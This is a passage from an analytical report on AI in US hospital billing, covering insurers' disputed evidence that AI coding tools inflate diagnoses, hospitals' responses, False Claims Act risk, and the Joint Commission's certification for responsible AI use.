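Burns and colleagues also estimated that replacing the hospital's billing models with an LLM would cost between $115,000 and $4.6 million a year in usage fees. About 90% of the upper figure comes from diagnosis coding, for which the researchers assumed the LLM would process each note up to 1,000 times, once for each group of codes. A hospital could avoid most of that cost by sorting notes first, as they suggest.

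The best evidence on coding time comes from a randomised trial in Taiwan, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Ten hospital coders alternated by week between manual coding and three AI tools for 13 weeks. Across 10,688 discharge summaries, they worked faster with every tool than they did manually, and the researchers report that accuracy did not fall.

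The tool that saved the most time scored 0.53 on a measure that, like the Dartmouth study's editing score, combines precision and recall, while the most accurate of the three scored 0.75. A hospital that judges coding tools only by speed could buy a less accurate one. Accuracy also depends on the setting. The best version of the model scored 0.78 at the hospital where the researchers developed it and 0.64 at another. US hospitals have different payment rules and records, so they would need their own tests.

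### Why the return looks easier to show

A hospital already records what it billed, what the insurer refused and what it received, so executives can compare these figures before and after installing a tool. Much of the billing work also follows written rules and is repeated thousands of times a month. Gross gives this as a reason for starting with coding. In Loeffler's report, Michael Peterson, a senior partner at McKinsey, makes a similar point about denials and following up on unpaid claims.

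A hospital can put a dollar value on an accepted billing code as soon as the insurer pays for it. The return on an AI scribe is harder to measure, because clinicians may use the few minutes it saves to see another patient, do more work in the chart or go home earlier.

But few hospitals seem to have seen a return yet. HFMA's *Most healthcare organizations are adopting AI in the revenue cycle* (2025), a poll with the billing software company FinThrive, found that 63% of organisations used AI and automation in the revenue cycle. Only 15% of those had seen a positive return, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. Many of the tools were probably too new to judge, but executives in AKASA's survey also named the lack of a clear return as an obstacle.

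Expectations have fallen too. McKinsey's *Healthcare revenue cycle management at a strategic turning point* reports that 8% of leaders at care providers expected a very high return from automation within five years, and another 42% expected a high one. In 2024, about half thought autonomous coding could handle more than 35% of outpatient coding, but a year later only a third thought it would reach 30%. The share who called AI and other advanced technologies a priority still rose from 33% to 51% over the same period.

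Some vendors' estimates of the potential gain are also easy to misread. Respondents to AKASA's survey thought that incomplete or inaccurate documentation put 8.49% of revenue "at risk", which Francis calculated as $80 million for a hospital with $1 billion in revenue. Revenue at risk includes money the hospital may receive anyway, so this isn't the amount a tool could recover. McKinsey's respondents reported writing off an average of 2.63% of net patient revenue because of clinical denials. That figure measures actual losses but leaves out diagnoses that the hospital never billed.

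AKASA's press release also reports that missed or inaccurate codes had a "significant impact" on revenue at 89% of organisations. In Fierce Healthcare's account of the same survey, 89% reported some impact, and 51% called it significant or very significant.

### Who pays for the gain

A billing tool can make money for a hospital by saving labour or by bringing in more revenue. Nebraska Methodist's automatic status checks save labour without requiring any insurer to pay more. But if a coding tool finds a valid diagnosis worth $9,000, the insurer pays the hospital $9,000 more for care the patient has already had.

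The hospital may be entitled to that money, but the extra payment doesn't make health care cheaper to provide, and the software costs money too. Private insurers can recover higher payments through premiums, so employers and patients may eventually bear part of the cost. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* links AI to higher-severity coding and higher spending, while AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated.

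#### Automation on both sides of a denial

Burns and colleagues write that insurers also use models, to process denials quickly and cheaply, which adds to the manual work of hospital billing staff. Denials seem to be rising. In the Guidehouse survey, 81% of health system executives had seen an increase over the past year. The share of all providers with a final denial rate above 5% rose from 12% to 20%. Digital Health Insights' *AI's benefits have reached the revenue cycle, but adoption remains uneven* (2026) cites an Experian finding that more than 40% of providers have at least 10% of claims initially denied, up from 30% in 2022.

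All of these figures come from providers, who have an interest in the dispute, and none shows that AI caused the increase. Insurers may also have good reason to deny more claims if hospitals are submitting more doubtful ones.

Suppose an insurer's new software raises a hospital's denials from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and the hospital buys an appeal tool that overturns 500 more of them than before. The vendor can correctly say that its tool recovered 500 claims, but the hospital collects no more than it did before the insurer automated, and both organisations now pay for software. The hospital would still lose money by giving up the tool, because those 500 claims would go unpaid. Comparing revenue with and without the tool can therefore show a large return even when the hospital is no better off than it was a few years earlier.

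Isaac Sieling of the consulting firm Huron told Loeffler that insurers and hospitals will either cooperate better or continue the same cycle of denials and appeals with different technology. Sieling doesn't think technology is the underlying problem, since the industry has had the tools to reduce friction for years.

Making appeal letters cheaper to write may not raise the share of appeals that succeed. In McKinsey's survey, disputes that providers escalated to the insurer took 36 days on average, and 43% ended in the provider's favour. Providers with dedicated, standardised denial-prevention processes won 47%, compared with 37% for those with limited or ad hoc resources. If a hospital uses AI to appeal every denial, including weak cases that staff used to drop, its success rate could fall even as the total it recovers rises.

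Preventing a denial is more clearly worthwhile because neither side then has to argue about the claim. Some prevention doesn't require AI. In the denial model study, one common reason for refusal was that the patient had enrolled in hospice care, which staff could easily check before billing.

Insurers and hospitals could also share tools. Owensboro Health in Kentucky is piloting Optum Real, Optum and Microsoft's platform for documentation, coding and claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool targets billing gaps at Kentucky system*. Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, also owns one of the country's largest insurers. A shared platform could settle coverage questions before the hospital sends a claim, saving work for everyone, but it would also give an insurer's sister company some influence over what the hospital documents and bills.

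## Does AI coding correct hospital bills or inflate them?

AI coding tools probably both correct hospital bills and inflate them. Insurers have shown that some hospitals now bill for far more complications without a matching rise in treatment. In the one chart audit they describe, most of the diagnoses didn't meet clinical criteria. But insurers haven't shown how much of the change is due to AI, and much of it came before 2024, when few hospitals had the tools.

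### Three ways to add a diagnosis

Suppose a woman loses blood during a caesarean, and her hospital adds acute blood loss anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding) to the bill. One of three things may have happened:

- She had anaemia that mattered, but nobody had recorded it. Her doctors repeated the blood test and gave her iron through a drip, but never wrote down the diagnosis.
- She had anaemia, but it was trivial. Her blood count dipped just below the cut-off, nobody acted on it, and she went home on time.
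- She didn't have anaemia. The software picked up one low reading that a repeat test showed to be wrong.

The insurer's claims database contains the same code in all three cases. The official coding guidelines are meant to keep trivial conditions off the bill by allowing a hospital to report a secondary diagnosis only if it affected the stay, for instance by requiring treatment, tests or extra monitoring. But a single repeat blood test can arguably meet that standard, so coders have to use judgement.

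According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), Brown University health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many of the diagnoses added by AI are legitimate ones that hospitals had missed, while others make no difference to the patient's care. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI software for healthcare administration, pointed out that a false diagnosis can also end up in the patient's medical record, where a doctor might rely on it years later.

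### What one diagnosis is worth

For an inpatient stay, Medicare pays roughly its base rate, $7,277 in fiscal year 2026, multiplied by the weight of the patient's diagnosis group. Major bowel surgery has three such groups. The weights below are round numbers for illustration, since Medicare revises the real ones every year.

| Version of the diagnosis group | Illustrative weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
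| No complication | 1.7 | About $12,400 |
| With a complication or comorbidity | 2.5 | About $18,200 |
| With a major complication or comorbidity | 4.8 | About $34,900 |

The operation could be identical in all three rows. An ordinary complication adds about $5,800 to the payment for an otherwise simple case, and a major one adds more than $22,000. Private insurers often pay by diagnosis group too, and their prices average nearly double Medicare's, so the same diagnosis could bring the hospital about twice as much from them.

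Only the most serious secondary diagnosis affects which version of the payment category the hospital bills. If the chart already contains one ordinary complication, a second one usually adds nothing. Hospitals that used to record few complications therefore have the most to gain from a coding tool, whether or not the added diagnoses are accurate.

### The insurers' evidence

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is a federation of 31 independent insurers that together cover more than 100 million people. It published two analyses of hospital coding in 2026, one in March and one in September.

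The March brief uses commercial inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. It covers diagnosis groups that have more than one version and counts an admission as "complex" if the hospital billed a higher-paying version. It then compares the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex admissions grew most with the other 90%.

The researchers also compared hospitals where the share of maternity admissions with a diagnosis of postpartum anaemia grew by more than 30% against those where it grew less or fell. They checked whether blood transfusions, one treatment for the condition, had risen as well.

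| Share of admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, at the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex, at other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Postpartum anaemia, at high-growth maternity hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, at high-growth maternity hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Postpartum anaemia, at other maternity hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
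| Transfusion, at other maternity hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the high-growth maternity hospitals, the diagnosis became three times as common, while the transfusion rate rose by 0.4 percentage points. Transfusion is a crude test, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, and even the other hospitals had only about one transfusion for every seven diagnoses. But the high-growth hospitals started with one transfusion for every five diagnoses and added only one for about every 20 extra diagnoses. The added cases were therefore probably much milder on average, and some may have been false.

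The best evidence of false diagnoses comes from one Blue Cross plan's audit of maternity charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers for growth in complex coding. The system recorded the diagnosis in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The plan and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria.

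If the audited cases were typical of 2024, fewer than 4.7% of the hospital system's maternity admissions had both the code and a valid diagnosis. That could still be more than in 2022, so the system may have corrected some real omissions while adding many more false diagnoses. One outlier doesn't show how common this pattern is in other hospital systems. BCBSA also doesn't report how many charts the plan read or whether the hospital system used AI.

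#### What the extra coding cost

BCBSA estimated the cost by comparing what its plans paid with what they would have paid if the complex share had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. For example, if a complex admission costs $20,000 and a simple one costs $12,000, raising the complex share of 1,000 admissions from 50% to 55% replaces 50 simple admissions with complex ones and adds $400,000. The calculation separates the effect of complexity from that of rising prices, but it doesn't show whether the complex share rose because patients were sicker or because hospitals coded more aggressively.

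BCBSA estimated that the anaemia code added $22 million to maternity care costs over the period. Across plans with about 62 million members, inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024. BCBSA attributed about a fifth of that increase, or a little under 2 percentage points, to coding without a corresponding increase in care.

BCBSA's national estimate is much larger. In its announcement of the research, BCBSA suggested that more aggressive coding with AI might account for about $2.3 billion of spending across the country, with roughly $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. The inpatient analysis can't support the outpatient estimate, which makes up more than 70% of the total. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes AI coding as having driven the whole $2.3 billion, a stronger claim than BCBSA's.

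The September study covers inpatient bills. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that greater complexity cost Blue Cross companies an additional $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and those of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, again without a matching rise in transfusions.

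The $942 million is less than $5 per person per year across more than 100 million members. It overlaps with the period covered by the March estimates, so adding them together would count some spending twice. Fortune (2026) describes a report on health costs that ranks AI as the top new pressure on spending, but not the biggest driver overall.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The March brief sorts hospitals by how fast their coding changed, not by whether they used AI. It then notes that the change coincided with the spread of AI tools, and as supporting evidence it lists press releases in which vendors and hospitals announced purchases.

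The timing of the rise supports AI as the cause less well than BCBSA suggests. The brief describes 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, but the complex share at the high-growth hospitals had risen from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023. More than half of the 13-point rise came during the baseline, and growth didn't speed up afterwards. A few hospitals had generative tools in 2023, but probably too few to explain the rise that year.

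Coding intensity, the number and seriousness of the diagnoses hospitals bill for, was also rising long before generative AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association itself cites two independent studies showing this. A study in JAMA Network Open linked growth in major complications between 2012 and 2016 to higher payments without a corresponding increase in disease severity. Federal inspectors found a sustained shift towards higher-severity Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019. Both changes happened while hospitals were using human coders and older software.

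If the top 10% of hospitals were about the same size as the others, they produced only about a quarter of the rise in BCBSA's figures. The other 90% had a much smaller average increase, 4.2 points, but there were nine times as many of them. BCBSA concludes instead that the top 10% drove much of the rise.

Some of the growth may also be catching up. The high-growth maternity hospitals started at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere, so almost half of their increase only brought them to the other hospitals' starting rate. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective* notes that not all documentation departments review obstetric charts, and that those that do often record this type of anaemia, especially after caesareans. A hospital that started reviewing maternity charts could see a jump without using AI. Catching up wouldn't explain why the high-growth hospitals ended up well above the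 others.

Still, AI probably has some effect, because many of these tools are designed to find additional diagnoses. BCBSA quotes one vendor that advertises a 5:1 return on its coding software from the first day, and another that claims its scribe brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician per year. Rotenstein and colleagues' controlled study of scribes found a gain of about $2,000. Such claims suggest that the tools raise revenue, but they don't show whether the added codes are correct.

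BCBSA executives are more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the new coding may be correct but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the chart supports, was likelier, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. The $942 million is best understood as the estimated cost of all the added complexity, and AI's share of it is unknown.

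### The hospitals' reply

The AHA answered the September study in a statement to CNBC and in a blog post on 5 October. In the statement, it said the analysis lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect quality, access or spending. It had already made its main arguments in an August fact sheet.

The AHA argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing and chronic disease is more common. It attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. It also cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index over the same years. But that index is the average weight of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill, so more aggressive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker. The rise therefore doesn't rule out the insurers' explanation.

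The AHA also notes that simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with a sicker mix of inpatients. This is a good explanation for a gradual rise at most hospitals and may account for some of the 4.2 points, but it doesn't explain the childbirth figures well, because births have mostly stayed in hospitals. An ageing population also can't explain why anaemia among new mothers tripled in three years at one group of hospitals while barely changing at the rest.

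The AHA's explanations also include changes to coding rules. Some of these changes concern evaluation and management codes, which mainly determine fees for clinicians' visits and have little to do with which diagnosis group an inpatient stay falls into. New rules would also tend to affect all hospitals at about the same time.

The AHA says AI tools make coding more precise and consistent, and that human checks and compliance audits keep it accurate, but it offers no measurements of accuracy. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that vendors similarly see their tools as correcting years of under-documentation and blame the billing system rather than AI.

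The AHA's last argument is that insurers do the same thing. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, which gives the plans a reason to add diagnoses. The AHA cites a 2025 MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This is a fair reason to doubt that insurers judge coding neutrally, but it doesn't show that hospitals' diagnoses are accurate.

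### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be a blinded chart review. Doctors would read charts from before and after a hospital switched on a coding tool, without knowing which period each chart came from or what the hospital had billed. For each possible diagnosis, they would judge whether the patient had the condition and whether it affected the stay. The sample would have to include patients whose bills didn't list the diagnosis, to show how often the hospital left out real conditions.

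A chart review can show whether diagnoses are right, but researchers would also need to know whether the tool caused the change in coding. They could study a health system that introduces the tool at different hospitals in different months. If complex coding jumps at each hospital soon after its start date, the tool is a likely cause, because an aging population wouldn't explain a sudden increase at each one.

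Researchers could also compare hospitals that have the tool with similar ones that don't. The two groups should have coded about equally thoroughly beforehand, since a hospital that recorded few complications has more room to increase that number. Researchers would also have to check whether the hospital hired more documentation staff or began reviewing new departments around the time it adopted the tool.

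BCBSA's March brief has a comparison group and an audit, but no adoption dates, and it doesn't describe the audit as blinded. Rotenstein and colleagues followed clinicians as five health systems introduced scribes, but they measured time, visits and revenue rather than the accuracy of diagnoses. The Taiwanese trial by Dai and colleagues comes closer to answering the question because it measured coding accuracy, but not under US payment rules.

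Hospitals and insurers would probably have to cooperate to get better evidence on whether AI coding corrects bills or inflates them. Insurers have claims from many hospitals, but the hospitals and their vendors know when each tool went live and may have logs of which diagnoses it suggested.

### How insurers are responding

Without waiting for better evidence, some insurers already "downcode" claims, meaning they pay for a less severe case than the hospital billed. The American Hospital Association says that insurers often do this with automated rules, without reviewing the medical documentation, and that they often reverse the cut when a hospital appeals.

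Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies. The two statements may be compatible if some insurers don't treat a reduced payment as a clinical denial. Hospitals would still have to appeal to recover the money.

Aetna took a broader approach. According to the AHA's *Health Plan Accountability Update* (2025), it announced that from 15 November 2025 it would pay for "low severity" inpatient stays at rates comparable to those for observation, a short hospital stay that insurers don't pay for as an inpatient admission. The AHA urged Aetna to withdraw the policy, arguing that it could weaken patients' protections and hospitals' ability to provide care.

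Automatic payment cuts treat all three kinds of added diagnosis the same way. At the hospital system in the Blue Cross audit, refusing to pay extra for any postpartum anaemia would have been right in more than 80% of the audited cases. At a hospital that codes carefully, the same rule would mostly withhold money it had earned.

Chart audits are fairer because someone looks at the evidence, but they take longer. Gale (2026) reports that insurers have begun to automate audits with AI as well. *Insurers Blame Hospitals’ Use Of AI*, a summary from KFF Health News, describes large insurers' plans to use more AI to counter what they call aggressive coding. BCBSA wants clearer rules that tie the severity of a diagnosis to objective clinical signs and treatment. Such rules could reduce disputes, but one that relied too heavily on treatment could penalise a hospital for sensibly deciding to watch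 and wait.

### Legal risk for hospitals

The False Claims Act makes it illegal to knowingly submit a false claim for federal money, including a Medicare or Medicaid bill. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove that a hospital intended to cheat. A hospital that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of what it recovers.

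The government already uses the Act against inflated diagnoses. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve upcoding allegations, in one of the cases the AHA cites against insurers. The Act generally doesn't apply to claims that hospitals send to commercial plans, like those in BCBSA's March brief. Insurers rely on their contracts, audits and other fraud laws for those claims.

A hospital remains responsible for a bill even if AI suggested the code. If a coder accepts an unsupported diagnosis by honest mistake, the hospital owes Medicare the difference but probably hasn't violated the False Claims Act. The risk of liability is much greater if the hospital's own audits have shown that the tool often suggests unsupported diagnoses and it keeps billing for them. Once a hospital identifies a Medicare overpayment, it generally has 60 days to report and return the money, and knowingly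 keeping it can create liability under the Act.

Records of how coders respond to suggestions could help either side in such a case. Cleveland Clinic, for example, could show that its coders rejected half of its tool's recommendations. But if a hospital's logs showed coders accepting nearly every suggestion within seconds, a whistleblower could use them as evidence that the human review was a formality.

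## The Joint Commission's certification for AI use

The Joint Commission's certification for the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) is good evidence that a hospital has rules, people and records for managing its AI tools, but much weaker evidence that the tools work, because the Joint Commission doesn't assess individual products. As of early December 2026, only one health system seems to have announced being certified, and it had already used its own AI governance framework for four years.

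### From guidance to certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI took about a year to get from announcing a partnership to offering a certification. On 11 June 2025 they promised playbooks, tools and a certification programme, and The Joint Commission presented the partnership as a way to spread good AI practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. They published their guidance on 17 September. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) reported that they planned to release a playbook by the end of the year, but CHAI's playbooks didn't come out until late May 2026. The Joint Commission launched the certification only days later, on 1 June. (Its president, Jonathan Perlin, justified the launch partly by saying that more than 80% of physicians use AI, which is the AMA figure that includes doctors who aren't sure.)

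The playbooks are CHAI's attempt to turn the guidance into steps a hospital can follow. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped develop them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks cover AI policy, organisational structure, resources, the management of tools from purchase to retirement, risk assessment, data, outside vendors, and training. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing from the law firm Baker Donelson, says the recommended controls vary with an organisation's size. Fierce Healthcare describes the playbooks as the framework for achieving certification, so a hospital with no AI governance would probably start with them.

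The 2025 guidance has seven elements, and the certification has five areas. The Joint Commission doesn't seem to have made the full standards freely available, but the headings and published descriptions show roughly which area each element went into.

| Element of the 2025 guidance | Area of the 2026 certification |
|---|---|
| AI policies and governance structures | Governance |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Privacy: effective data management. Transparency: transparency, education and training |
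| Data security and data use protections | Effective data management |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Monitoring, evaluating and validating safety, effectiveness and responsible use |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | No area of its own |
| Risk and bias assessment | Risk and bias reduction |
| Education and training | Transparency, education and training |

Incident reporting is the only element that lost its own heading and has no obvious place under another. The guidance recommends that hospitals report AI-related harm and near misses, with identities removed, to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. The Joint Commission may have moved this into the monitoring area, or may have left it out because it is awkward to require a report that is supposed to be voluntary. Hospitals can send such reports to ECRI, a patient safety organisation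 that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

Other parts of the guidance became firmer in the certification. The guidance says that hospitals "should" have AI policies. Tonoc Bonilla (2026), an attorney at the law firm Horty Springer, writes that the certification standards address whether an organisation has a written, organisation-wide policy that sets criteria for which tools it covers and lists permitted and prohibited uses. The guidance also suggests an "AI dashboard" but doesn't explicitly ask for a complete list of tools. Ken Grubbs, who runs accreditation and certification at the Joint Commission, told Healthcare Dive that organisations now need some type of registry of the products they use and a way to track changes to them.

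### What a hospital has to show

To earn the certification, a hospital that uses an AI scribe in its clinics and an LLM that proposes billing codes would have to show that it manages both tools properly, or at least that it has a reason for leaving one out.

#### Governance

The hospital needs a written AI policy and someone in charge of AI use. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend a leader with suitable technical expertise, ideally in AI, but an existing committee can do the oversight work. The hospital's board should get regular updates on how the hospital uses AI, the results, and any possible adverse events. A reviewer could check this by reading the policy, asking who the leader is, and looking for mentions of AI in board minutes.

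The Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on the governance committee. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that it decided against this because a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine with AI, for example, couldn't be expected to find seven people with different expertise to vet the purchase.

The nonprofit Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) is independent of the certification but shows what the records could look like. Its model register lists every approved tool with a risk tier, a responsible owner, an approval date, and the status of the vendor's privacy agreement. A separate appendix holds the names and contact details of the people in each role, so the hospital doesn't have to revise its whole policy when someone leaves. The institute also wants the register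 to include AI that comes with the EHR, such as Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals can easily miss because they never bought it separately and the vendor may not label it as AI.

#### Data management

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The agreement commits the vendor to protecting the data. Under the guidance, hospitals should also encrypt patient data, restrict access and audit the access logs, test their security regularly, and have a plan for breaches.

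It's harder to control what a vendor does with data once patients' identities have been removed, because HIPAA's rules on protected health information no longer apply to properly de-identified data. A scribe company that has permission to de-identify old transcripts could therefore use them to train its next model, unless its contract with the hospital forbids it. The guidance suggests that hospitals list the permitted uses in the contract, ban attempts to re-identify patients, and reserve the right to audit the vendor and penalise violations.

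A reviewer can check for these terms by reading the contract, but that won't show whether the vendor follows them. A hospital may also have the right to audit its vendor but never do so.

#### Risk and bias reduction

Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor about a tool's known risks, biases and limitations, and about the populations the vendor tested it on. CHAI publishes a standard form for the answers, called the Applied Model Card. For the scribe, the hospital might ask how often it makes errors when transcribing patients with strong accents. The hospital would then give the tool a risk rating and record the reasons, which a reviewer could ask to see.

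Under the guidance, a hospital should also check for bias on its own patients, though much of this is qualified with "when possible". A small hospital may have too few patients in some groups for a meaningful test. KHI suggests asking vendors whether they have validated a tool on rural, low-volume or critical access populations, and recording the answer even if it is "not validated". This takes little effort, and the hospital would at least know to watch an unvalidated tool more closely after launch.

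#### Monitoring and validation

The hospital has to keep checking its tools after they go live, because vendors update them and patients change. The guidance recommends that the hospital agree with each vendor on how the vendor will report updates, so that the hospital can do an extra check after a major one. For the scribe, the evidence might be a change log and a comparison of sampled signed notes with what people said during the visits.

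How often a hospital checks a tool should depend on how close the tool is to patient care decisions and what could go wrong if it performs badly. The guidance says hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, while tools for administrative or documentation tasks "can be checked periodically". Baker Donelson proposes a similar risk ranking, with AI whose output reaches patients or affects their care at the top, scribes in the middle, and tools that draft claims and appeals at the bottom.

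This ranking makes sense for patient safety, but it gives little protection against inaccurate bills. Coding tools are far removed from direct patient care, so a hospital could follow the guidance and still check them only occasionally. Yet most of the anaemia diagnoses in the Blue Cross audit failed to meet clinical criteria. The guidance's definition of health AI covers coding tools, but its main monitoring recommendation concerns the safe performance of "AI-enabled clinical tools", so it is unclear how closely a reviewer would examine them. A hospital's ordinary billing audits are probably a better safeguard.

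#### Transparency, education and training

Staff need training for the specific tools they use, and they should know where to find the hospital's AI policies. For the scribe, a doctor would need to learn what errors to look for in a draft, and a coder would need to learn when to reject a suggested diagnosis. The hospital could show training records for both. KHI notes that traveling and agency staff can easily miss this training because they may not go through the usual orientation.

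The guidance recommends notifying patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent where relevant. This gives hospitals wide discretion over when to do either. KHI's template includes a script, approved by the chief medical officer, that staff read to patients before using each ambient scribe. Hackensack Meridian Health, the first certified system, tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, but this only helps patients who think to ask.

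Consent is also a legal problem. Baker Donelson describes proposed class actions alleging that healthcare providers broke the law by using AI scribes to record visits without proper consent. Most vendor contracts make the healthcare organisation responsible for consent, so a hospital can't assume its scribe vendor has handled it.

### The review at Hackensack Meridian

About two months after the certification launched, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first organisation to earn it. The system has 18 hospitals and is one of the largest in New Jersey.

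The Joint Commission reviewed it using tracers, the method it already uses to inspect hospitals. In an ordinary inspection, a surveyor might pick a patient and follow that patient's care through the records and the staff involved. In the AI review, the surveyor picks a tool. Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, described the process in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026):

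1. The surveyor chose a tool from the health system's inventory.
2. The surveyor asked for the vendor contract, the data that Hackensack Meridian had used to evaluate the tool, its process for putting the tool into use, and its method of rating the risk.
3. The surveyor interviewed several people involved with the tool, including users, about how they were or weren't using it.

The contract, with one of the health system's biggest corporate partners, was long and heavily negotiated. Klein thought it was a good choice because it showed how the system handles a complicated partnership. The choice may also have favoured the system, since lawyers and executives are likely to take more care over a huge contract than over a small tool that one department bought on its own.

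The interviews are probably the most useful part of the review, because staff may not have read even an excellent policy. In a Wolters Kluwer report cited by Healthcare Dive, only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was addressing AI governance. Klein said the interviews were meant to reveal whether staff follow a tool slavishly or don't know it exists. One emergency nurse told the surveyor that the AI's output was another data point, like a white blood cell count, to consider alongside everything else about the patient.

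That is a sensible way to use a risk score, but it works less well for generative AI. A nurse can give a score more or less weight, whereas a doctor who signs a drafted note has to decide whether each sentence is true. Klein's account doesn't include a tracer on an AI scribe or a billing tool. For a scribe, a surveyor could ask for the hospital's own audit of signed notes, then ask a few doctors what they last corrected in a draft.

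#### What a tracer can miss

Klein describes the surveyor picking a tool from the inventory, although the headline in Digital Health Insights is "every tool gets traced". Tracing every tool at a large health system would take far too long, but a sample can miss a lot. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI tools and never gave 10 of them a risk rating. A surveyor who picks one tool at random has a 10% chance of finding the problem, and one who picks five has about a 42% chance. Surveyors can improve these odds by choosing tools that look likely to cause trouble.

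A surveyor who starts a tracer from the inventory also can't select a tool that isn't listed there. If doctors are consulting OpenEvidence on their phones without the hospital's knowledge, the surveyor will find out only if someone mentions it in an interview. The same is true of an AI feature that the EHR vendor switched on but nobody added to the inventory.

#### Time, cost and renewal

The certification process took Hackensack Meridian three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. The health system had already been using its governance framework for four years, and it weighs every potential AI tool against seven "governance pillars" before using it in a clinical setting. A hospital that first has to build a framework would likely need much longer. KHI's example timetable allows three months to assign roles, set risk rules, train staff and list all active tools, followed by another nine months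 for work such as adding AI clauses to new vendor contracts.

Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes in more detail a similar review, for a sister certification for hospitals that reuse patient data for purposes such as research or developing algorithms. One reviewer conducts it by video in a single day. The reviewer reads policies, including one on validating algorithms, discusses how the organisation acts on its monitoring data, and checks staff files for evidence of training. At the end, the reviewer lists any failures to meet the standards, which the organisation then has to fix.

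The AI review seems to follow the same general approach but may differ in the details. For example, applicants for the health data certification get 30 days' notice of their first review, which wouldn't fit into Hackensack Meridian's three weeks unless those weeks began after the notice. Repeat reviews come with seven business days' notice, which is still enough time to tidy up some paperwork, whereas hospital accreditation inspections are unannounced.

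The price of the AI certification depends on the organisation's type and size, but the Joint Commission doesn't seem to have published the amounts or announced how long the certification lasts. The health data certification lasts two years, according to Joint Commission (2024). If the AI certification lasts as long, a hospital could replace or substantially update most of its generative tools between reviews, so the quality of its own monitoring would matter more than what the surveyor saw.

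### Certification, accreditation, clearance and validation

The certificate covers a hospital's AI practices, though people can easily mistake it for approval of the hospital's AI tools. Four separate judgements are relevant, and different bodies make them.

| Judgement | Who makes it | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital accreditation | The Joint Commission or another approved accreditor | Whether the hospital as a whole meets health and safety standards |
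| RUAIH certification | The Joint Commission | Whether the organisation has good processes for managing AI |
| Clearance of a medical device | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether a company may market a particular device for its intended use |
| Validation of a product | The hospital, the vendor or outside researchers | How well a particular tool performs a task, ideally on the hospital's own patients |

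For example, software that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans could perform poorly at a hospital with older scanners or different patients, even if the FDA has cleared it. The hospital would discover this by validating the software locally. Certification would show that the hospital has a process for such checks, but not that it did this one well, and accreditation would show even less about the software.

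The FDA had authorised more than 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2026, according to Baker Donelson, which advises hospitals to validate tools locally even if the FDA has cleared them. Ordinary AI scribes and billing tools generally don't count as medical devices, so the FDA doesn't review them, and the Joint Commission doesn't review them as products either. For much of the generative AI that hospitals use, the hospital or its vendor may be the only one checking the product.

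The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that the certification doesn't evaluate whether a use case is appropriate. A hospital could have a good process for approving AI and still approve a bad use, such as sending patients AI-written replies that no clinician has read. A surveyor might well object, but certification isn't an endorsement of how the hospital uses AI.

### Rival programmes

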